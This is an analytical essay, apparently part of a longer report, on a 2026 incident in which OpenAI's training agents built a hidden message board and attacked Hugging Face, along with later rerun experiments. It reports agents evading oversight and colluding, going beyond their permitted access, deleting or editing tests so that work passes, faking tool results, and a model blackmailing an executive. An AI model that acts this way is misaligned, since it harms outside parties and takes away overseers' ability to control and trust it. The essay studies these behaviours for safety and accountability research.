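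Agents had also begun leaving one another messages on the software server during training in May. OpenAI believes this resulted from training with an official tool for working together, which taught the models that cooperating is useful. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, increased sharply.

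So the agents may already have had a general tendency to look for another way when the intended one fails, and to work with any other agents they find. Such a tendency would explain the volunteers without assuming a wholly new purpose. It also fits Christiano's argument that training will favour cheating if it sometimes rewards cheating. But to predict the attack on Hugging Face, a forecaster would also have needed to know about the impossible tasks, the shared server, the exposed credentials and the false belief about the judge.

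The tendency also depends on the model's instructions or the software around it. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. That prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. If the model's only goal were to pass, its behaviour should have changed this much only if it took the new prompt as a sign that going out of bounds would make it fail. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result does not separate their effects.

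## Rival explanations of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, commentators drew sharply different conclusions from the same facts. Some argued that the agents had only been obedient, and others that they had behaved much like people. A third group objected that any talk of what the agents wanted drew attention away from OpenAI's own mistakes. Much of the disagreement is about what the word "purpose" means or who should take the blame, so these views are not simply competing answers to one question.

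### Did the agents just obey?

The labour researcher Enrique Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, argues that the attack shows how little agency the agents had. He defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and tests for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. His argument has these steps:

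1. A system that could originate goals would have questioned an absurd task, and probably refused it.
2. The agents' tasks were absurd, since at least 30 per cent of them were impossible as instructed.
3. The agents kept trying to pass anyway, and broke into Hugging Face for that reason.
4. So they could not originate goals.

Fernández-Macías adds that real agents would have broken out to be free. But this assumes that anything with goals of its own wants freedom. An agent that had come to care about cracking difficult programs for its own sake would also have stayed at its task and looked just as obedient.

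He anticipates the objection that people also carry out absurd orders. He replies that a person who does so has to overcome their own judgement, values or discomfort, whereas these systems have no ends of their own that an order could conflict with. But the claim that they have no such ends is his conclusion, so he can't also use it to support his argument.

A few agents refused to join the attack, which by his own test should count against his explanation. He answers that the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, so the refusals were only statistical variation. On that reasoning, almost no refusal could count against his explanation, because he could attribute consistent refusals to training and inconsistent ones to chance. A more informative test would compare the messages read by the agents that refused with those read by the agents that joined. A systematic difference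 would show that the refusals were more than chance, though not that they came from the agents' own values.

"Obedience" is also an odd description of agents that pursued the pass offered in their instructions by breaking those instructions, often knowingly. It fits the agents that volunteered to end their own runs even less well, because their task did not include helping other agents pass. Fernández-Macías replies that such systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves, and that OpenAI had trained these models to help one another. But then the assigned goal comes from the training, not the task. If every goal that training produces counts as assigned, no trained system could ever have an unassigned goal, whatever it did.

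### Imposed purposes and an agent's own

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) goes further than Fernández-Macías by accepting that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his paper in the journal *Mind & Language*, he argues that their purposes are currently imposed from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own.

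Shea's condition concerns how a purpose arises. He holds that purposes in nature arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour, and that current AI systems lack this connection. On his view, then, an agent does not acquire a purpose of its own by pursuing a goal its developers did not want. If training accidentally left OpenAI's model with the misaligned goal of passing tests by any means, that goal was still imposed on the model.

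The philosopher Tom Cochrane defends a similar view in *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026). He traces the goals of living beings to the processes by which they constantly rebuild their bodies and stay alive. A hungry person, for example, buys a sandwich because they care about eating. An AI agent can invent unexpected sub-goals, but Cochrane compares these to running past a defender in football, which has no point unless the player is trying to score. On his view, stealing Hugging Face credentials was a sub-goal of this kind, and the humans who set the test supplied the larger goal.

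An external origin isn't enough to make a purpose imposed. A fox didn't choose to be hungry; its hunger came from evolution, which is as far outside the fox as training is outside a model. The difference has to lie in how the purpose is connected with behaviour. Finding food keeps the fox alive and able to look for more, but passing a hacking test does nothing comparable for an agent. Reinforcement learning does strengthen successful behaviour, but the developers decide what counts as success.

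Shea does not think that only biological things can have purposes of their own. He writes that AI systems could develop in that direction, and he already sees "tiny hints" of it. A system whose purposes arose along with its behaviour, as an organism's do, would therefore change his verdict. On Cochrane's version, one candidate might be a program that had to earn the computing time it ran on and formed its aims around that need. A more destructive attack would not change it, because an agent can do any amount of damage for an imposed purpose.

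This distinction differs from the one between a fixed objective and a situated purpose. The volunteers may have formed the purpose of helping their peers only after finding the message board. Their purpose would then be situated, but it could still be imposed in Shea's sense.

Another of Shea's requirements is easier to check against behaviour. Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that agents need ways of balancing their goals, so that one action does not undermine what they are trying to achieve with another. OpenAI's agents sometimes failed at this, for example when they wrote their plans for cheating in the record they expected a judge to read. But Shea also says that substantial incoherence is normal in people, so such lapses count more against a high degree of agency than against any agency at all.

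### Goals that nobody designed

*Goals Without Authors*, from the AI safety organisation LawZero, defines "implicit agency" as goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify. By contrast, agency is explicit when engineers put a model in a loop that keeps prompting it to act until the task is done, because anyone can see that the loop makes it persist.

LawZero traces implicit agency to both main stages of training. A model first learns to continue text written by people, many of whom are pursuing goals, and so learns what pursuing a goal looks like. Reinforcement learning then pushes it to act as a coherent agent and not just imitate one. As an example from real use, LawZero cites an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a connection through the firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

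The essay does not discuss Hugging Face, and the attack doesn't fit neatly under either explicit or implicit agency. OpenAI deliberately trained the model to persist and to cooperate, but nobody designed the secret message board or chose Hugging Face as a target. The unwanted behaviour grew out of abilities that OpenAI wanted, so it is hard to separate the two kinds of agency.

LawZero denies that anyone intended these goals, but it still traces them to human writing and human-run training. Shea can accept this and still call the goals imposed. It is harder for Fernández-Macías to accept, since he says that AI agents always follow goals defined by human beings. LawZero's examples count against his claim if he means goals that someone stated, but not if he includes the accidental effects of training.

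Experiments can test LawZero's claim that developers cannot reliably suppress a drive once training has fixed it deeply in a model, and some results count against it. LawZero itself mentions a Claude model that blackmailed a fictional executive in a test and stopped when researchers told it to put ethical principles first. OpenAI's preliminary measurements also suggest that its product prompt and software can make attacks outside the task more than 100 times rarer. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If one in 10 would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20 attackers among 20,000 agents, and LawZero could reasonably say that this isn't reliable suppression.

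### What talk of beliefs and goals explains

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues for describing the agents in human terms because doing so predicts their behaviour better. He notes that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than a description of its arithmetic does, although nobody thinks Stockfish is conscious. He argues that treating the agents in the attack as human-like explains why some gave up their runs for others, why planners and workers emerged, and why some agents argued or refused. On his account, anyone who sees only a program producing text needs a new theory for each of these behaviours.

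A more exact version of the argument would be:

1. It is reasonable to attribute goals and beliefs to a system when this predicts its behaviour better than any available alternative, as in Dennett's intentional stance.
2. The goal of passing, together with a false belief in a judge, accounts for days of work by hundreds of agents.
3. In practice, nobody can predict the same behaviour from the numbers in the model's weights.
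4. So it is reasonable to attribute that goal and that belief to the agents.

This version predicts that agents that knew the scorer checked only the flag would have submitted it and stopped. If such agents had attacked Hugging Face anyway, the supposed belief would not explain the attack. The argument does not depend on the agents having feelings. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who defines wanting as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Gowers thinks the attack and similar incidents have shown beyond reasonable doubt that AI systems have wants of this kind.

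Gowers's definition depends on what a system does, and its training reward is only a clue to what it will do. Cheung's further claim, that a model trained with a reward therefore wants the reward, doesn't follow from that definition. The CoinRun agent earned its reward in training by reaching coins, but later ran past them.

Goedecke's own claim, that the agents are broadly human-like, is looser than the four-step argument and harder to test. He counts both the agents that cooperated and those that refused as evidence for it, so to be testable it would need to predict how many would refuse, or which ones. Taken literally, it would also have misled a forecaster. Cheung warns against assuming that an AI won't go to such lengths for a trivial test just because a human wouldn't. If 1,200 people had discussed a break-in for days, one of them would probably have told an outsider, but no agent alerted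 a human.

According to Goedecke, people who thought of AI as human-like arguably predicted cooperative, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009. A prediction deserves more credit than an explanation made afterwards, but this one is so general that it would fit many possible incidents.

### Objections to the language

The best-known human description of the agents is in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He describes three secret "civilizations". The first arose during training, the second hacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's own systems. He compares the agent that sent the first message in July to Philip of Macedon, and its successor as coordinator to Alexander the Great. He writes that other agents became "giddy with excitement" when they found the message board.

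The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this account dangerously misleading. He argues that the agents are software, neither conscious nor alive, so they cannot feel, want, assume or die. In his view, describing them in these terms draws attention away from OpenAI's lax safeguards, obscures why the agents acted and encourages calls for AI rights. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) endorsed Seth's criticism and reprinted much of it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

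Some of the words Seth forbids, such as "giddy", imply an experience, but "wanted" and "assumed" need not if they describe behaviour, as Gowers proposes. Patel also implies an experience when he guesses that a few hours probably felt to the agents like a week of banging their heads against a wall. He could delete every sentence about feelings without losing a step in his explanation of the attack. But he needs the agents' assumption that a judge would check their records to explain why they didn't submit the flags they had.

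Seth also holds that agents follow their code just as water runs downhill. But no programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. If Seth counts the model's weights as code, the agents' behaviour does have a complete mechanical explanation. But so does a homing torpedo's, so such an explanation doesn't by itself rule out a purpose.

Seth also dismisses a useful question. Readers of the reports were debating whether the volunteers had sacrificed themselves or were doomed anyway, and he answered that neither was true. We can avoid the word "sacrifice" and ask whether agents that still had a good chance of passing ended their runs as readily as agents that thought they had none. The answer would show how much the agents' own scores influenced their behaviour.

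Wright (2026), in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, quotes Patel's reply to his critics. Patel says that if he met an alien species behaving this way, he would not hesitate to call its collective a civilization. He sees no value in avoiding the language of intention when behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". This is a good defence of saying the agents "wanted" and "collaborated", but it doesn't justify claims about how they felt.

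The harms that Seth predicts depend on how readers react. Researchers could measure this by giving one group Patel's account and another a plain account of the same facts, then asking both who was at fault and what the agents would do next. If Patel's readers blamed OpenAI as much as the other group did, and predicted the agents' behaviour as accurately, two of Seth's three worries would look much weaker. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who has the opposite worry. He thinks people who see these systems only as tools will underestimate how active and capable they are. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also at Google DeepMind, wants researchers to drop words such as "self-sacrificing".

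### The decisions at OpenAI

Other critics object that explaining the attack by the agents' goals leaves out the company. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but criticises "radical intentionalists", who accept no other kind of explanation. They ignore Dennett's design stance, and with it the decisions of the system's makers. He argues that this suits AI companies because it moves accountability from the design of the machine to the machine itself. The title of Salvaggio's *The System From Nowhere* (2026) refers to talk about AI that leaves out the people who designed it.

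Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make a more specific case. They propose to treat the attack as a set of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. Their timeline relies mostly on OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
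|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using a message board and had forbidden internet access | Took no action to shut it down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | Staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | Someone or something had gained administrator control of the software server | Made partial repairs, then resumed the hacking tests |
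| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to confirm that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face | Shut down the research models on 23 July, but found a copy still running on 29 July |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company that had these warnings and the power to stop the tests is accountable for the result. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the models misbehaved may end up building the company's defence for it. Their timeline also supports the claim that these agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week if OpenAI had not resumed the tests on 7 July. The case against management would be weaker if evidence showed that the warnings never reached anyone able to act on them, or that competent safeguards would also have failed.

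They go too far, though, when they describe a model's outputs as simply the result of human processes and decisions. Management's choices explain why the agents had the opportunity, but not why nearly all the agents on the message board joined the attack once one had got in, since no manager decided that they would. The explanation also matters for prevention. If agents joined because others were joining, OpenAI should cut off their communication, but if they joined because of a false belief about the scorer, telling them the rules might help.

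### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

These disputes call for different kinds of evidence, and some depend less on evidence than on a choice of definition or a moral judgement:

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a false belief about the judge cause the attack? | Fact | How agents behave when they know how the scorer works |
| Did the volunteers give up a real chance of passing? | Fact | Their remaining budgets, and what they had been able to achieve |
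| What did OpenAI's staff know before 7 July? | Fact | Internal messages and testimony |
| Is a goal that training left by accident an "assigned" goal? | Meaning | An agreed definition |
| Does a purpose of one's own have to arise as an organism's does? | Meaning | Philosophical argument, then facts about how the system came to have its purposes |
| Should writers avoid saying that agents "want" things? | Fact and values | Studies of readers, and a judgement about which errors matter most |
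| Should OpenAI answer for the attack? | Responsibility | Facts about its decisions, together with legal and moral standards |

Evidence about the agents' behaviour is most relevant to the first two questions. It can't settle the third, on which published accounts conflict. Patel writes that in early July OpenAI still did not realise the agents had turned the server into a secret communication network, but Nguyen and colleagues say staff had seen message-board activity in May and linked it to the server in June. Both accounts could be partly right if different teams knew different things.

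People can agree about every event in July and still disagree about what "agency" means. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define it as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obviously had agency in this sense, whether or not they meet Fernández-Macías's stricter definition. But once we have chosen a definition, behaviour can become relevant again. To apply Shea's requirement of unity, for example, we would check whether the agents undermined their own plans.

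Responsibility for the attack depends less on whether the agents had purposes than critics of calling them "rogue" fear. Goedecke imagines overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI hacking Hugging Face as part of a project. We would still blame the company, and we wouldn't have to deny that the interns had intentions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes a similar proposal for the law, in which courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes while attributing it to the people or companies behind the system. The proposal relies partly on the doctrine that employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work.

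That doctrine also shows why Nguyen and colleagues have some reason to worry about the word "rogue". Employers can often escape liability if an employee acted entirely for purposes of their own, and a company might try to say the same of its agents. Shea's argument would count against that defence, since he holds that even misaligned systems do not yet have purposes of their own. The evidence that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to try to pass a test OpenAI had given them would also count against it.

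## Running the agents again: testing an explanation by changing one thing

The accounts of the Hugging Face attack rely on records of what the agents did and wrote. A record can show that an agent read other agents' messages just before it joined the attack, but not whether it would have joined anyway. To find out, researchers can sometimes restore the agent's computer to an earlier state, delete a message and let the agent carry on, which they couldn't do with a person.

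The method has five steps:

1. Record the trajectory, along with the files and running programs the agent was using.
2. Choose a point just before the behaviour in question, and restore everything to how it was then.
3. Change one message, tool or instruction.
4. Let the agent continue many times with the change and many times without it.
5. Compare how often the behaviour occurs.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides counterfactual reasoning into three parts. Abduction means inferring the circumstances from what happened, including any that nobody observed. Intervention means changing one of them. Prediction means working out what would have followed. A historian has to do all three by argument, but someone with a saved copy of an agent's computer can look up most of the circumstances, make the change and rerun the agent. The copy usually doesn't include the random numbers used to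 pick each word, so each rerun draws new ones, and the results show what the agent tends to do from that point.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent reads a message from another agent and then breaks a rule in its instructions. Researchers return the agent to its state just before it read the message, then run it 20 times with the message and 20 times without it. The agent breaks the rule in 16 of the runs with the message and 4 of the runs without it.

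The effect of the message is the rate with it minus the rate without it:

effect = P(crossing | do(message)) − P(crossing | do(no message))

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) use this measure to test reports of harm by AI agents. The "do" means that the experimenter decides whether the message is there. Otherwise, the comparison could mislead, because an agent stuck on an impossible task may be more likely both to look for messages and to cheat.

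In the example, the effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 20) ≈ 0.126

A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.35 to 0.85. The message clearly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs.

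A single rerun would prove very little. Suppose the message had no effect and the agent crossed the boundary in half of all runs. One rerun without the message would still have an even chance of ending without a crossing, which would make the message look like the cause. A single rerun could also make a real cause look irrelevant. With the rates in the example, one in five reruns without the message ends in a crossing.

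Even precise rates cannot show for certain whether the message caused the original crossing. If 100 runs with the message were repeated without it, with the same luck in each, then at the rates in the example 80 would end in a crossing with the message and 20 without it. At most 20 of the 80 would have ended in a crossing anyway, so the message made the difference in at least 60, which is 75 per cent of the 80. It therefore probably made the difference in the original run.

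### Why reading the log is not enough

Researchers usually explain agents' failures by having a person or a language model read the finished records and label each failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such labels cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. One widely used set of labels includes failure to check the work, which its creators found is also common in successful runs.

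ActBench is a collection of 24,000 agent runs, many of them with planted malicious content. Its records don't show whether that content is more dangerous when it reaches the agent through an online service or through a local file. Services were the route in 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks that could be classified, but the benchmark's designers had used services in 84.6 per cent of the tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds of success through a service were 1.15 times those through a local file, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

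Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Anyone making such a claim should rerun the agent from a saved state with that part of its history changed, or use a method that uses fewer resources and has been checked against such reruns. They should also report how closely the restored agent matches the original when nothing is changed.

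The history can be changed in four ways, which the coding agent that deleted three failing tests can illustrate:

| Change to the history | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct it | Replace the agent's mistaken account of the fault with a correct one |
| Change the source | Attribute the same remark about the tests to the user instead of the agent |
| Replace it with neutral text | Swap the reports of failing tests for harmless text of the same length |
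| Add something | Insert an error message that never appeared |

Changing the source of a statement can greatly affect how a model responds to it. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, moving the same wrong statement from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user or a tool made the model 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct it.

The second requirement comes from a test of saved states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved identically to one another, even when the restoration was inaccurate. When tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, the copies behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points. When tools failed 20 per cent of the time, they differed at 20 of the 24 points. The saved files did not include the environment's position in its sequence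 of random numbers, so every copy restarted from the same wrong place. Saving that position removed all the differences.

The test used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the final result of the task was the same every time, so it doesn't show that such errors change what AI agents do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also haven't yet applied their standard to a real failure. Their argument for rerunning agents relies mainly on the logic of cause and effect, which is sound without such a demonstration.

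Reading the record still helps in deciding what to change. *Why did my model do that?*, an Alignment Forum post about investigating models' motives, recommends first reading the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses. It reports that careful changes to the prompt or the surroundings were by far the most effective way to check them.

### Asking for help on a message board

The attack on Hugging Face began when agents asked one another for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. Wang and colleagues rebuilt this step as part of ROGUE-AI, their system for reconstructing reported incidents. They ran 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers on an offline network. Half of the agents could not finish their task because they lacked their decryption key, which, according to a note, had gone to a different agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a message board,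 and no rule forbade the agents from using the board.

Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for it, the first after about a minute. In the changed condition, the same line of the file listed a read-only copy of some data instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it. Across all agents, the share that posted requests was 16 percentage points lower in the changed condition (0 of 70 against 11 of 70). The agents without a key all read one another's posts, so this evidence is weaker than 70 independent trials per condition would provide.

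Both explanations predict this difference, because the change removed the agents' knowledge of somewhere to ask. An agent that wants to finish its task will ask for help if it knows where to ask. An agent that forms its purposes from its surroundings may also start asking when it sees a board.

Another version added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. This counts against any explanation that says the agents mainly follow their instructions. The rate was higher than before, but this version also added a sentence about scoring, so the result doesn't show that the rule encouraged posting.

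The replica did not reproduce the cooperation seen in July. None of the 233 agents that held keys across the runs opened the board, so no agent passed a key to another.

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, reproduced four steps of the incident separately, with 64 runs of each:

- leaving files on a shared server while trying to get internet access
- asking other agents for help
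- sharing ways around the restrictions
- using a shared method to reach a simulated Hugging Face

Each run had one real agent, and a program played the others. Asking for help was the hardest step to reproduce. It became much more common when the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that it had been trained to collaborate effectively with other agents when helpful.

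That result gives some support to a situated purpose. The sentence did not change the task or the score, so an agent that cared only about finishing should have asked for help about as often as before, unless it took the sentence as a hint that the others would answer. The researchers meant the sentence as a rough substitute for OpenAI's training in cooperation. The result suggests such training could matter, but a sentence in a prompt may work differently from training.

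The rest of the reproduction is less informative about causes. It shows that publicly available models can behave in these ways, but for the other three steps Slocum and colleagues report no comparison that changes only one thing. They also had to guess what was on the real message board, and they say that requests for help depended strongly on which notes the agent found there.

### The example of other agents

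Some agents in July gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to join the attack. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether a peer's example makes an agent break a rule. Zhang used seven programming tasks, each with a real fault in the software and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agent could make the test pass only by editing it, which its instructions forbade.

A script first ran the tests so that the failure was on record, and Zhang saved the result. Every condition started from that saved state, with a different message to the agent. In one, another agent had edited the test and nobody had punished it. In another, someone had reversed the edit as a violation. A third contained a false claim that a person in charge had given permission. Zhang ran these conditions with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Added up over all three models and all versions of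 the instructions and tools, the results were:

| Message to the agent | Valid runs | Runs in which the agent edited the test |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of other agents or permission | 46 | 0 |
| Another agent edited the test, without punishment | 53 | 0 |
| Another agent edited the test, and someone reversed it | 51 | 0 |
| False permission | 52 | 3 |

If the agents' only objective were to make the tests pass, we would expect them to have edited the test in nearly every run. None did so without the false permission, so this objective predicts their behaviour very badly.

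The result also counts against a simple situated explanation, on which agents do whatever they see their peers doing. One version of the instructions told agents never to treat a peer's behaviour as permission, which could explain why they made no edits under that version. But the other version had no such warning, and agents still made no edits in 30 runs with a peer's example. Zero edits in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. The example was also much weaker than in July, because it was a two-sentence report about one agent, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face could see hundreds of others at work.

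The false permission fits an objective such as "finish the task within the rules", because an agent that believes it has permission no longer thinks the edit breaks a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the three edits, both in its seven runs with a full set of programming tools. It made none in its seven runs with tools that made editing harder. If the tools made no difference, both edits would fall in the first group by chance about 23 per cent of the time. Zhang warns that the full set both made editing easier and gave the agent more abilities.

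In a separate experiment, Zhang let three agents share a message board without planting any example on it. When one agent posted a claim about the fault, the others usually checked the code before acting on the claim. In July, by contrast, agents often took up jobs from the board with little thought. The difference could come from the models, the number of agents or the size of the task, which Zhang's experiment doesn't separate.

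### Changing what the agent knows

In the reproduction by Slocum and colleagues, some agents found the code that scored the experiment, inferred that posting a request for help would raise their score, and changed their behaviour accordingly. The researchers excluded these runs because they were trying to measure unprompted requests. The runs are still useful evidence here, since an agent maximising what it believes to be its score would behave this way. But they are not a controlled comparison, because agents that look for the scoring code may differ from those that don't. Giving the code to a random half of the agents would be a better test.

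Wang and colleagues changed what agents knew in a controlled way. In one of their reconstructions, running a set of software tests wipes a company's live database. For each model, they took the reconstructions in which it had most often done harm and added a note after every tool result. With a neutral note, the models did harm in 83 to 98 per cent of runs, depending on the model. When the note stated the hazard but not its consequence, they did harm in 58 to 82 per cent. When the note also gave the consequence, such as the loss of the database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 1 of 40 runs, and the other models in at most 62 per cent.

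For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this result counts against the objective of completing the task regardless of damage, because the warning did not make the harmful step any less useful for the task. The result fits an agent that wanted to avoid damage all along but had not foreseen it, but it also fits one that took the warning as a new instruction and formed a new purpose. A note that described the consequence as something the company wanted could help distinguish the two explanations.

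Wang and colleagues also reran individual decisions. They stopped 208 harmful runs at the first harmful step, then had the same model choose that step again, five times with nothing changed and five times after each of several single edits. An edit counted as removing a cause only if it at least halved the rate of harm, the 95 per cent intervals did not overlap, and a neutral note of the same length reduced harm less. At least one edit met this standard in 118 of the 208 runs.

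The most common cause, found in 63 runs, was that the task asked for the harmful step or pressured the agent to take it. In 53 runs, a warning before the step, whether early or late, was enough to prevent it. These groups can overlap, because 62 of the 118 runs with an identified cause had several. In the other 90 runs, no edit met the standard, and in 42 of those the agent kept taking the harmful step even after a warning right before it. The test may have missed causes in the 90 runs, because with only five choices on each side, the intervals separate only if harm falls from five out of five to none.

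Across all the reconstructions, differences between situations accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2 per cent. Knowing the situation would therefore help much more in predicting harm than knowing the model. But five models with the same fixed objective would also behave alike in each situation and differently across situations, so this result does not by itself support situated purposes over a fixed objective.

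### What reruns cannot settle about July

Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to rerun the internal research model behind most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not query it even during their six days at OpenAI. The company told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either. The experiments above used other models. Zhang's study included GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents, but safety filters kept Slocum and colleagues from using it for the last two of their four steps.

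To restore one agent's situation on 11 July, researchers would need access to the model, the message board, the hundreds of other agents writing on it, and Hugging Face's servers as they were that morning. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts contain only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and at least 96 transcripts include tool results that agents had faked.

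Editing the history can also create a situation that makes no sense. If researchers delete the coding agent's record of removing three tests but leave the tests missing, the agent finds an unexplained gap that wasn't there in the original run. Its reaction is little evidence of why it removed the tests. To find out, the researchers would have to restart the agent from a point before it removed them, or restore the tests as well as deleting the record.

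Even a change that makes sense can alter several beliefs. Suppose researchers remove the post announcing that an agent had read files on Hugging Face's servers, and far fewer agents then join the attack. Agents who read the post learned that a way in existed, that other agents were using it, and that the servers might hold information about the scorer. Any of these could have made the difference. *Why did my model do that?* raises the same difficulty of knowing what a change to a prompt actually changes.

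And as the message board in ROGUE-AI showed, a clean result doesn't help to choose between two explanations that both predict it.

### A change that would separate them

The agents in July had worked out how to produce correct flags but did not submit them, because they thought a judge would read their records. An experiment could start from that point, using simulated servers instead of Hugging Face's, with an agent that has an impossible task, can produce its flag, and has just found the message board.

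Researchers would vary two things independently. An official notice would say either that a judge will read every record, or that the scorer accepts any correct flag from any agent, however the agent got it. The board would show either most of the other agents joining the attack or very few. In every condition, it would contain the same information about how to get in and what the servers might hold. The two explanations make these predictions:

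| Notice and board | Maximising the believed score | Taking a purpose from the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, most others joining | Submits the flag and stops | Joins the attack |
| No judge, few others joining | Submits the flag and stops | Submits the flag and stops |
| Judge, most others joining | Joins if the servers might help | Joins the attack |
| Judge, few others joining | Joins if the servers might help | Stays out |

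The first row gives the clearest test, because once a correct flag is sure to pass, nothing on the servers can raise the agent's score. Because the notice covers every agent, joining wouldn't raise the group's score either. The last row is harder to interpret, since an agent that cares only about its score might conclude from the low turnout that the attack is useless.

An agent might also distrust the notice, so researchers could let it submit its flag, confirm that it has passed and that the result is final, and leave it running. If it then joined the attack when most others were joining but not when few were, its own score could not explain the difference. If it stopped in both cases, that would count against the explanation that it took its purpose from the other agents.

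Twenty runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference as large as the 0.6 in the invented example, but not a modest one. If 60 per cent of agents joined in one condition and 40 per cent in another, the interval around that 20-point difference would extend 30 points either way with 20 runs per condition, and about 14 with 100. Outside researchers could run this experiment on public models now, but only OpenAI could run it on the model behind most of the attack.
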